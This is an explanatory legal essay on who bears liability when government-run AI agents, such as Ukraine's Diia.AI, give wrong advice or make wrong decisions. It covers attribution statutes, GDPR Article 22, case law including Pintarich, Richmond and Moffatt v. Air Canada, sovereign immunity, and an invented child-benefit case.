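# Who Is Liable When a State-Operated AI Agent Platform Causes Harm

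## Government AI agents and the parties behind them

A state-operated agent platform is a service through which a government lets AI agents deal with citizens or act for them, whether a public body runs it or a company does on the government's behalf. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take steps towards a goal, such as filing a form or starting a payment, rather than only to answer questions. Several governments now offer such agents to the public or plan to, usually using a private company's model. When an agent gives false information, makes a wrong decision, misdirects money or treats people unequally, the party that has to put the matter right may be the state, the firm that built the system, the company that supplied the model, the bank or the citizen. Courts have so far decided few cases about AI agents, so most of the law comes from disputes over older automated systems.

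### Answering and acting

In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI agents as systems that perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools to reach specific goals and adapt as circumstances change (quoted in Inria Chile, 2026). The part of this definition that matters for liability is that agents act upon their environment.

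Britain's GOV.UK Chat generates answers from pages on the government's website and links to those pages, but it does not act for the user. The Government Digital Service manages the tool on behalf of the Crown. Its terms of use, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), put the risk of error on the reader: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." Uzbekistan's state portal similarly calls AI responses "advisory in nature" in *Information on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. However a court would treat such clauses, they make some sense when citizens can check the linked page and fill in the form themselves. If software files the form for them, they may not discover a mistake until it has affected them.

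The line between AI assistants and AI agents is not always clear. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation distinguishes them in its April 2026 guide, *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* ("From AI assistants to AI agents"). It says an assistant normally stays inside the chat and responds to explicit requests, while an agent receives a goal, plans the steps, chooses its tools, acts in outside systems and corrects its own course. But the ministry acknowledges that assistants are gaining the same abilities. Google's Gemini, for example, can add a meeting to a user's calendar when asked.

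### Ukraine's Diia.AI and the Emirati plan

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has its own platform to classify. Diia is the state app and web portal for documents and public services, and Diia.AI is the agent inside it. The ministry showed Diia.AI to the president on 1 September 2025, according to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025), and opened it on the portal that autumn. Its first service was the income certificate. A citizen types a request, and the document arrives in her Diia account with a notice by email. On 14 May 2026 the ministry added the agent to the mobile app, where it issues residence certificates for adults and children and handles traffic fines, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). On that date, the ministry still called the agent an open beta that was "still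 learning".

Helping citizens pay fines is the closest Diia.AI comes to handling money. According to Veronika Dovhaniuk in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application*, the chat shows the amount, date and details of the violation, the citizen pays, and a receipt appears in the chat. The agent supplies a payment link, so a person still makes the payment. That may change. In August 2026, alongside the column *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026), the news site РБК-Україна ran a headline saying that Diia's AI would be able to pay fines itself.

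The service has grown since May. In September Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, explained a new function in a column for 24 Канал, *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (2026). When a user asks for her credit history, the agent checks whether she still has a free report due this year, takes her verified tax number from the system, sends the request to a private credit bureau and returns a PDF. InternetUA reported in *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) that the ministry also plans to have Diia use registry data to offer people the state programmes and payments they qualify for, with a first service by the end of 2026. That would bring the app close to welfare decisions, where mistakes do people more harm than a wrong certificate does.

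The number of people who rely on it is harder to determine. EconoTimes, in *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), reported the ministry's figure of 3 million for the mobile agent and more than 350,000 users by June for the separate portal assistant. In March 2026, when the portal assistant had more than 200,000 users, it had delivered a little over 6,000 certificates, or about one for every 33 users, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). Most people seem to have been asking questions, so wrong information was the most likely harm at that stage.

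The United Arab Emirates has announced a much larger project. Its government wants to convert half of its processes and services, within two years, into models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently" (Dubai Protocol, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, 2026). РБК-Україна reported the target as half of federal sectors, services and operations. When the cabinet affairs minister briefed the country's vice president on 12 May 2026, the team was still identifying the requirements and mechanisms for the shift. The official account of that meeting does not list services or suppliers, or address who is responsible for a wrong decision. As of that review the programme was still a target, so Diia.AI remains the more useful example for legal analysis.

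The two governments also differ on how much to delegate to AI. The Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation advises in its guide that an AI system should not make decisions with financial consequences on its own in fields such as the civil service and the courts. The stated purpose of the Emirati plan is for AI to make decisions independently.

Other governments are still working out their rules. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has issued an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI, and that the standard's existing requirements continue to apply. Officials from several countries have formed a Working Group on Agentic AI in Government under the OECD's committee of senior digital officials. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), published in September, the group's members wrote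 that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. They use "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries but not each step. A citizen harmed by such a system may therefore have trouble identifying a specific step that a person chose.

### Who controls what

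A single chat window can have up to five organisations behind it, each controlling something different. When an error causes harm, a court or an ombudsman will usually want to know who could have prevented it.

| Party | What it controls | In Diia.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, whom the agent serves | The wording of the request, and the payment if she must approve it | Any user of Diia |
| Deploying agency, the public body in whose name the agent acts | Which tasks the agent performs, and the legal power to make or cancel a decision | The Ministry of Digital Transformation, drawing on state registries |
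| Platform operator, the body that runs the shared system | Connections to registries, records of what the agent did, the power to switch it off | The ministry, for now |
| Contractor, a private firm that builds or runs the system under a contract with the state | Instructions to the model, links to other software, testing | The ministry credits two donor-funded projects with support |
| Model provider, the company that supplies the AI model | The model's training, its versions, often the cloud service it runs on | Google |
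| Bank | The account, the customer's identification, the movement of money | Banks that identify users through BankID |

One organisation can fill two of these roles, and a role can pass from one organisation to another. In *We have completely rethought what we are doing with Diia*, dev.ua reported that the minister then responsible for Diia said it would become a state-owned company with a commercial model. The platform operator would then be a company, usually with its own legal personality and assets, and an injured citizen might have to work out whether to complain to the company or the government.

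Control over the model is also split. Diia.AI first ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation in *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025). *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, adds that the model received further training on material from Ukraine's digital services, that a filter screens every query, and that registry data stays out of the cloud. Kyslyi writes in 24 Канал that the system masks personal data before a request reaches the cloud model. The registries are also involved. Diia sends a one-time request to the relevant registry, shows the result and keeps no copy, deputy minister Valeria Koval told WIRED Greece in *Βαλέρια Κοβάλ* (2026).

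These details help locate the source of an error, since the citizen sees the same window whichever part fails. If a certificate carries the wrong address, the fault more likely lies with the registry or the software that fetched the record, because Google's model should never have handled the address in the clear. If the chat wrongly explains who must file which form, the fault much more likely lies with the model, whoever tuned it or whoever wrote its instructions.

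She may also get some of the blame. Answers vary with the wording of the question, according to the register entry on *Diia.AI*, and the clarity of the request affects their quality, so a ministry could argue that she asked badly. But at the mobile launch the ministry itself promised, "You go about your life, while the government works in the background 24/7," as Komersant Ukrainian quoted in *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*. It is hard to fault people for inattention that the ministry invited.

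The Ukrainian guide is one of the few government documents that try to allocate responsibility along this chain. Under the guide, the model's developer should build in basic safety mechanisms and identify the model's systemic risks. The agent's developer should adapt and strengthen those mechanisms for the particular use. The organisation that deploys the agent should assess its effect on people's rights and monitor it in operation. The guide also grades systems by autonomy, from level 0 (no AI) to level V (no human confirmation), and describes who is responsible at each level. At level II, where a person approves nearly every result, the user who confirms the action is responsible. At level III, where the system acts within set policies while a person watches and can step in, the supervisor is responsible. At level V, the ministry describes responsibility as blurred and critically hard to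 attribute.

The ministry's summary table puts Diia.AI at level III, but its chapter on level II also presents it as Ukraine's example of an AI assistant. At level III, a supervisor answers for a bad result, presumably someone on the state's side. At level II, it could be the citizen who pressed the button, because the ministry defines "user" as any person or organisation that interacts with the system. The levels are only recommendations with no legal force, but citizens can hardly be expected to know who is responsible when the body that runs the agent classifies it in two ways.

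Contracts could settle some questions of liability between the organisations involved, but not for citizens, who are not parties to them. Some governments are better equipped than others to write these contracts. The OECD found that only 21 of 36 member countries give central support for buying AI goods and services, and it lists accountability and dependence on a single vendor among the things governments need to manage better.

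### An invented case

The following case is invented, and the agent in it does more than Diia.AI does today. The agent's tasks are still realistic, because the World Economic Forum (2026) lists eligibility assessment and fraud detection among the government work that suits agents.

A parent receives a child benefit of 400 euros a month. The ministry that pays it runs an AI agent, which a contractor built on a private company's model. When she gets a pay rise, she asks the agent whether she has to report it, and it tells her she does not. Later the system selects her for a check, partly because she holds a second nationality. During the check the agent misreads an income record, stops her benefit for five months, and raises a debt of 2,400 euros for supposed overpayments, although she owes nothing. In the same period the agent pays her 120-euro fine twice from her bank account.

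She is missing 2,000 euros in benefit and 120 euros from the second payment, and she faces a demand for 2,400 euros more. A lawyer would probably cost more than she could recover, which is one reason such errors can go uncorrected for a long time.

### Three questions inside one

Asking who is liable for all this runs together three questions, and they can have three different answers.

The first step is what lawyers call reversal, which means cancelling a wrong decision and restoring the earlier position. Here that means reinstating the benefit, paying the 2,000 euros of arrears and striking out the debt. Only the ministry can do this, because only it has legal power over the benefit. Even if the contractor repaired the software, the claimant would still be without her money. The duplicate fine is different, because either the bank or the authority that received 240 euros for a 120-euro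 fine could return the excess. India already has a payment protocol for agents, but such a protocol does not by itself decide who refunds a wrong payment.

Reversing the decision does not make up for every loss. Suppose she went into overdraft in the third month and paid interest, or lost her flat. Arrears paid in the sixth month do not cover that. She needs damages, which are money for loss caused by a legal wrong, and a decision can be mistaken without being the kind of wrong for which the state has to pay. Her selection for checking is even harder to remedy because it cannot be undone. Cancelling the debt does nothing about the use of her nationality, so any remedy the law offers for that will have to be money, a formal finding, or a change to the system.

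If the ministry compensates the parent, it may be able to recover the money from the contractor, and the contractor from the model provider. This kind of claim, by whoever paid the victim against another responsible party, is called recourse. The parent takes no part in it and may never learn the outcome, but it affects the next parent because the organisation that finally bears the cost has the strongest financial reason to fix the agent. If the contract caps the contractor's liability at a low figure, or the model provider's standard terms exclude this kind of loss, the cost stays with the ministry, and so with taxpayers, while the firms best placed to find the fault lose little by leaving it unfixed.

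## When a machine's act or statement binds the state

The law must treat an agent's act as the ministry's own before anyone can make the ministry reverse a decision or pay compensation for it. Lawyers call this attribution. It rarely causes trouble with a human official, because an officer who holds the power signs the letter and the agency answers for it. Software holds no legal powers and cannot be sued. Legislatures have mostly dealt with this through statutes that assign a computer's output to a named office, and courts have had to work out what happens where no such statute exists. As a result, citizens are fairly well protected against a machine's wrong decisions but much less so against its wrong advice.

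### Statutes that assign the computer's decision

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary of the department use computer programs to make any decision the Secretary could make under social security law, and it treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own. A claimant can therefore appeal against it as she would against a person's decision, and the department cannot respond that nobody made a decision. But she cannot challenge the decision merely because no human considered it.

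Britain adopted a similar rule in 1998. Section 2 of that year's Social Security Act, *Use of computers*, allows the minister's benefit decisions to be made by "a computer for whose operation [an officer of the minister] is responsible". If a private firm working for the minister could make the decision, the firm's computer can make it too. Using a contractor therefore does not change whose decision it is, though it may strongly affect who finally pays.

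In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) put the number of such provisions in Australian statutes at 46 by 2024. They complained that Parliament had added them piecemeal, in many cases with no safeguards. Government drafters now have a standard approach in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). Under the note, a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make a decision under that legislation, and the law must name someone with ultimate responsibility. The note requires this to be "a natural person" but also allows it to be the agency itself, if the agency is a separate legal entity. This makes little difference to an injured citizen, because the agency pays the compensation either way.

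A decision can be attributable to the state and still be unlawful. Brennan and colleagues give the example of Australia's employment department, whose system cancelled jobseekers' income support. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found those cancellations unlawful, and the department had to answer for them because they were still its decisions.

German law limits when a machine may decide at all. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 January 2017 according to Ludwigs and Velling, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it for that kind of decision and the decision leaves no discretion or room for evaluative judgement. Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* gives the original text. The provision in Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcasters to send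 fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee, again only where no discretion is involved. Social benefits fall under a separate code, which is more permissive. Section 31a of its tenth book allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

Brennan and colleagues use a made-up benefit to explain the difference between rule and discretion. If the law grants it to everyone whom a database lists as a citizen, a program can check the list at least as well as a clerk. If the law grants it to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, someone has to judge the risk. Section 35a applies this test to the legal rule, whatever the quality of the software, so a language model that judged poverty better than most clerks still could not lawfully decide. In the running case, the agent misread an income record. What the record showed had one right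 answer, so even a strict rule like Germany's might have let the agent handle that task.

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for disabled people. A 2026 bill set out to automate parts of it, with "protections and requirements" on how to do so, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). As introduced, the bill allowed programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian statute that expressly did this.

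Their most practical objection was that wrong automated decisions would be hard to correct. The scheme's chief executive could replace a wrong decision with a better one, but could not delegate that power to staff and had no duty to consider a request to use it. The scheme's law also prevents chief executives from reviewing their own decisions, so claimants might lose much of their access to internal review. A July amendment added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). That notice does little for someone whose support plan is wrong. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) shows that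 Parliament passed the bill in August and that it is in force. If the critics are right about the correction power, a statute can make clear that a decision is the state's and still leave the claimant worse off than if a clerk had made the mistake.

Australia has no general law on automated decisions. The royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, called for a consistent framework. The Attorney-General's Department then began consulting on a general law in 2024 with *Use of automated decision-making by government*. In September 2026 Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* proposed a mandatory framework. The government is unlikely to support it because it is still developing its own, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

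### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows most clearly what happens without such a statute. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer named Celantano, who had the power to do so, spoke to both men and then keyed some details into a template system, which generated and sent a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. In it the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, paid by 30 January 2015.

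Celantano had not read the letter. Pintarich had asked for the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money. His bank relied on them in making the loan, and he paid in full and on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

All three appeal judges read the letter as an agreement to take the lump sum and close the account, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that the office had made no decision to waive the interest. They reasoned that such a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had wrongly believed that he lacked the power to waive so large a sum, and he had reached no conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make people doubt whether they could rely on government letters,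 but they thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

Kerr, dissenting, doubted that. He pointed out that government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he thought an official who issues something in the form of a decision should not be able to disown it because he had meant something else. Kerr also raised the position of the bank, which was not a party to the case and may have made a loan it would otherwise have refused.

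Pintarich might have done better with a claim in contract, or in estoppel, the rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. The judges raised both arguments at the appeal hearing but refused to let him add them so late, because the tax office would have run its case differently if he had argued them from the start. In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

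*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) called this a missed opportunity, and a later article, *Deliberation and automation*, argues for a flexible, modern meaning of "decision". Huggins reports that the tax office told the Senate it would make its automatic letters reliable. But according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the office maintained in its formal response to the ruling that a waiver of interest needs a mental process as well as a communication.

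AI agents make the majority's test in *Pintarich* harder to accept. When an agent grants a waiver by itself, nobody reaches a conclusion, so the waiver is not a decision unless a statute like section 6A makes it one. The same reasoning should protect people from an agent's refusals. If nobody decided to stop the parent's benefit, her entitlement continued and the ministry owes her the arrears. That argument seems sound, though the point did not arise in *Pintarich*. Even so, errors for and against a person would differ in practice. Someone who receives a false demand can dispute it before paying, but Pintarich had borrowed and paid before he learned that the favourable letter was not binding.

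German law gives more weight to what the citizen received. Under section 43 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a decision takes effect with the content the authority announced, and section 48 limits the authority's power to take back an unlawful grant of money from someone who justifiably relied on it. Under rules like these, a taxpayer in Pintarich's position would have had a much stronger case.

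### When a score is already a decision

Across the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition with exceptions. A decision may be fully automated if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money can't freely refuse consent, so the agency will nearly always need a law that authorises fully automated decisions.

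One way to avoid the article is to have a person formally make the final decision. The Court limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it claimed not to make decisions.

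The ruling treats the score itself as a decision, made by the company that ran the software before anyone acted on it. Suppose the contractor's system gave the parent a risk score and caseworkers stopped payments for nearly everyone with a high one. The score would then fall under Article 22 even though caseworkers signed off on stopping the payments, and the ministry would need a law authorising the scoring. National courts still have to decide what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. It is also less clear that being selected for a check affects a person as significantly as losing a benefit does. A breach of Article 22 may support a claim for damages, which has its own conditions.

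Britain has since relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps a tighter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

### Wrong advice and public money

The strictest rule on false information comes from the United States Supreme Court in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, drew a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much in other work. When he had the chance to work overtime as a school bus driver, he asked the Navy's personnel staff how much he could earn. They gave him an old limit that Congress had since changed. He relied on it, earned too much and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

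The Court refused to make the government pay. Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and Congress had provided no pension for someone with Richmond's earnings. An official's mistake could not change the statute. The majority also feared that agencies would stop giving advice if every error could cost them money. Marshall, in dissent, thought Congress would hardly have wanted to penalise a man for following the government's instructions.

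In *Richmond*, everyone accepted that the personnel staff worked for the government and had given the advice. Richmond's claim failed because the advice could not entitle him to a benefit that the statute denied. It would also have failed if a chatbot had given the same advice, even if Richmond had proved that the advice was attributable to the government.

American law softens the result in some cases. Under the Social Security Administration's regulations, a person who accepted an overpayment because of wrong information from an official source within the agency is considered without fault and may qualify for a waiver of the debt. A person who faces a penalty for doing what an official said was allowed also has an argument that a person seeking an extra payment lacks. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after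 the chairman of a state commission told them they had a right to refuse.

English courts are more willing to hold a public body to its word, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. The statement must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification. If it is, the court asks whether going back on it would be so unfair that it amounts to an abuse of power, and weighs that unfairness against the public interest. In *Coughlan* (1999) the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could stay in her nursing home for life. A claim is stronger if the person relied on the statement, or if it was made to a few named people rather than the public at large.

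The doctrine does not require an authority to do what a statute forbids, and *Richmond* starts from roughly the same limit. But many statutes leave authorities some choice, including whether to pursue a debt. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court held it unlawful to insist on recovering more than £8,000 in universal credit from a claimant after officials had repeatedly and wrongly assured her that she was entitled to it.

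Wrong advice can do more damage when it keeps someone from claiming at all. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a social security official wrongly told a mother that she did not qualify for a benefit, so she did not apply until about a year later. The Supreme Court denied her the payments she had missed. German social courts have developed a remedy for this mistake. As far as the law allows, the office must put the claimant in the position she would have been in with correct advice, for instance by treating a late application as if it had been made on time.

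### Chatbots, companies and disclaimers

The treasury rule does not protect private companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The correct rule was on another page of the same website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

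In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". He thinks the same reasoning should apply to any site that uses AI to summarise laws and government procedures. He is right that whoever runs a chatbot is responsible for what it says, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation lists among the risks of even basic AI tools that people will shift responsibility by pointing to what the AI said. The duty to pay is harder to apply to a government. An airline that honours a wrong promise spends its own money, but a ministry may have no legal power to pay the sum its chatbot mentioned.

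New York City launched such a chatbot on its MyCity site in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site, found that the chatbot's answers would have led users to break the law. According to the chatbot, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Ten Markup staff members asked the voucher question, and all got the wrong answer.

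The site carried a warning that the chatbot might make mistakes. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Mayor Eric Adams conceded the errors and kept it running. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said the city would drop it to save money. If the city had fined a landlord for refusing a housing voucher on the chatbot's advice, he would have had a decent argument against the fine. But the tenant he turned away would have had a claim against him, and he would have struggled to recover any damages from the city.

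Governments often rely on disclaimers here. Uzbekistan's *Information on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* calls its AI answers advisory and makes users responsible for "independent and prudent use" of them. It also requires users to base anything official on verified documents from the relevant authority. In England, such a notice would most weaken a claim based on legitimate expectation, which requires a statement free of relevant qualification, because an answer given under such a warning hardly meets that test. It would also weaken a claim for careless advice, since the claimant has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer. But an unfair notice may have no effect under British consumer law, which counts the activities of government departments as business. *Moffatt* and the Google ruling suggest that courts are reluctant to accept the argument that users should have checked.

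A disclaimer about information does not apply to a decision. If the ministry stops a benefit the claimant is entitled to, a notice that the chat may contain errors does not make the stoppage lawful. Referring users to official documents also helps little when the agent itself issues them, as Diia.AI does.

### Registering agents, or making them persons

Some writers think that existing law will not keep up and that agents need their own legal status. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register in which every agent is a legal object tied to at least one identified person or organisation. Each agent would carry terms that software can check whenever the agent acts, and revoking its authority would stop it. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not under what legal authority it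 acted or who is responsible for it.

A citizen dealing with a state-run agent usually knows which ministry is behind it, but she may not know whether the law authorises what it does. Section 35a and section 6A both depend on whether a particular law permits a particular automated act, and a register entry that named the law would let a claimant check this. Blycha and colleagues concede that some agents will remain outside the system and that ordinary common-law liability will continue alongside it. Registration also would not settle whether wrong advice binds anyone. Another difficulty is that claimants suing the state would be relying on a register that the state itself keeps.

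Making the agent itself a legal person is a much bolder idea. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems need no legal personality. An agent owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless someone first gave it a fund, and a ministry could escape liability by blaming the agent.

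Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that Roman law faced a version of this problem with slaves, who were not legal persons but could trade using a fund that their master let them manage. Creditors could sue the master for up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if he had ordered the deal. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine an AI system's goals, foresight and safeguards as evidence of the choices people made in building and using it, without treating the system as a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out AI personhood.

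*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay reach a similar result. They argue that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to whoever built or deployed it without first deciding what the agent is, and they call personhood "a blunt instrument". They would have courts consider, among other factors, whether the system's design invites reliance and whether its users are vulnerable, and both factors fit a benefits agent well. Under a 2025 California law, according to Lee and colleagues, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Even in the United Arab Emirates, where the government wants agents to make decisions independently, the cabinet's secretary-general insisted in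 January that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

### The parent's pay rise

Suppose the law required the parent to report her pay rise, although the agent had told her otherwise. The rise did not change her entitlement, so she lost no benefit by following the advice, but the ministry could now fine her for her silence or treat it as a sign of fraud. Her case is strongest here. In the United States she could argue from *Raley* that the state may not punish her for following its own answer. In England it would help her that she asked a specific question about her own case and got a clear reply, and that probably nothing would stop the ministry from waiving the fine. If she saw a disclaimer, that would be the ministry's best response.

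If the rise should instead have reduced her benefit by 40 euros a month, and she drew the full amount for ten months, she has received 400 euros too much because she believed the agent. A court following *Richmond* would hold that the answer gave her no right to the money, though she could ask for a waiver if the benefit had a rule like the social security one. An English court could consider whether it was fair to pursue the debt, as one did in *R (K)*. Neither court would order the ministry to keep paying the extra 40 euros now that the mistake is known.

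Her position also depends on how the agent phrased its answer. "You do not need to report this change" is an assurance about her own case, while "small changes in income usually need not be reported" leaves her to judge whether hers must be. An agent may give either answer to the same question on different days. The ministry holds the log, and unless she took a screenshot, she will have only her memory of what the agent told her.

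## Sovereign immunity and its exceptions

A court may accept that an agent's mistake was the ministry's own act and still award no money, because under sovereign immunity nobody can sue a state, or make it pay, without its consent. States consent through statutes called waivers, each with its own conditions and exceptions, and legislatures wrote most of them with human employees in mind. Britain and Australia gave up most of their immunity decades ago, so disputes there are mainly about fault. The doctrine remains strong in the United States, where people can usually get a government computer's wrong decision cancelled and often recover the money it cost them, but seldom receive compensation for the harm it did in the meantime.

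### Why states have immunity

The usual defence of immunity starts with the argument that damages come out of taxes the legislature voted for other purposes, so a judge who awards them is redirecting the budget. Contino and Kuersten (2023), in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a report for the US Congress, add that officials who fear lawsuits may choose what limits the government's liability over what serves the public. Defenders also cite the separation of powers, because a negligence claim can lead a judge to second-guess a policy choice that belongs to elected politicians. These arguments also apply to AI agents. If a ministry had to pay damages for every agent error, it might keep a paper system that makes more errors, because people rarely sue over ordinary slowness.

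The case against immunity is that it leaves the victim to bear the loss. Until 1946, a person injured by a federal employee could only ask Congress for a private bill, a statute paying one named person. Congress considered more than 1,700 of these bills in 1939 and 1940 and passed more than 300, and critics complained that success depended on political favour. Immunity also weakens the incentive to be careful. A government that saves wages by automating benefits, and pays nothing for the errors, has a reason to automate before the system is ready. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) gives the example of a screening system that wrongly marks an application as suspicious, which delays help.

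The arguments for immunity seem strongest when the complaint is about a policy, such as how much to spend on testing, and much weaker when it is about an error, such as a misread payslip. The United States paid about $525 million under the federal waiver of immunity in the 2022 fiscal year, a small sum for a government of its size. But exceptions to the waiver exclude many claims, so this figure does not show what a full waiver would cost.

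### Suing the US federal government

Congress gave up part of the federal government's immunity in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim damages. The Act lets a person sue the United States for injury, death or lost property caused by a federal employee's negligent or wrongful act on the job, if a private person would be liable for the same act under the law of the state where it happened. The claimant has two years to present the claim to the agency, which can then settle it. If the case goes to trial, a judge decides it without a jury.

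If the parent's child benefit came from a federal agency and she sued for her overdraft interest and lost flat, a breach of a federal benefits statute would not be enough by itself. No private person pays child benefit, so she would need some duty that a private firm could also owe her under state law, perhaps a duty to handle records carefully.

She would also have to show a wrongful act by a federal employee. The statutory definition covers officers and employees of federal agencies and "persons acting on behalf of a federal agency in an official capacity", and software would not ordinarily count as a person. So she could not rely on the agent's misreading of her income record as the wrongful act. She would have to identify a person whose conduct led to it, such as an official who approved the agent without testing it on irregular earnings, or one who ignored complaints.

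If a contractor's engineers caused the error, the claim against the government fails, because the Act excludes independent contractors. Courts decide who is a contractor mainly by how closely the government controls the detail of the work. An agency that buys an agent as a finished service controls little of that detail. The stoppage would still be the agency's decision, even though the firm's carelessness led to it. The claimant could sue the firm, which may claim that the government's immunity extends to it. Appeals courts disagree about whether a company can ever count as a federal employee, which would matter if a government-owned company ran the platform.

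She could not sue the careless official instead. The Act protects federal employees from personal liability for torts they commit in the course of their work, and they keep that protection even when an exception also protects the government. As Contino and Kuersten acknowledge, some victims end up with nobody to sue.

### Choices and statements

Even if the parent could identify a careless federal employee, the claim would face the discretionary function exception, which preserves immunity when an employee's conduct involves judgement or choice. The government has used it to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos, Agent Orange and HIV. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and developed it in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991).

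A court first decides whether the employee had a choice. In *Berkovitz* a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family argued that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the regulations required. The Court let the claim go ahead, because an official who must follow a specific rule has no discretion to protect. If the employee did have a choice, the court then decides whether public policy considerations could guide that kind of choice. In *Gaubert* federal regulators had become closely involved in running a savings bank, and its largest shareholder blamed them for his losses. The Court protected even their day-to-day management decisions. The officials did not need to have actually thought about policy, as long as the choice was open to that kind of reasoning.

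The exception probably covers choosing a model, deciding how much to test it and deciding whether staff should check each stoppage, because each choice weighs cost and speed against accuracy. The parent then faces an obstacle whether she sues over the error or over the decisions behind it. Misreading her record involved no policy, but no employee did it. Employees did set up and supervise the agent, but that work involved policy.

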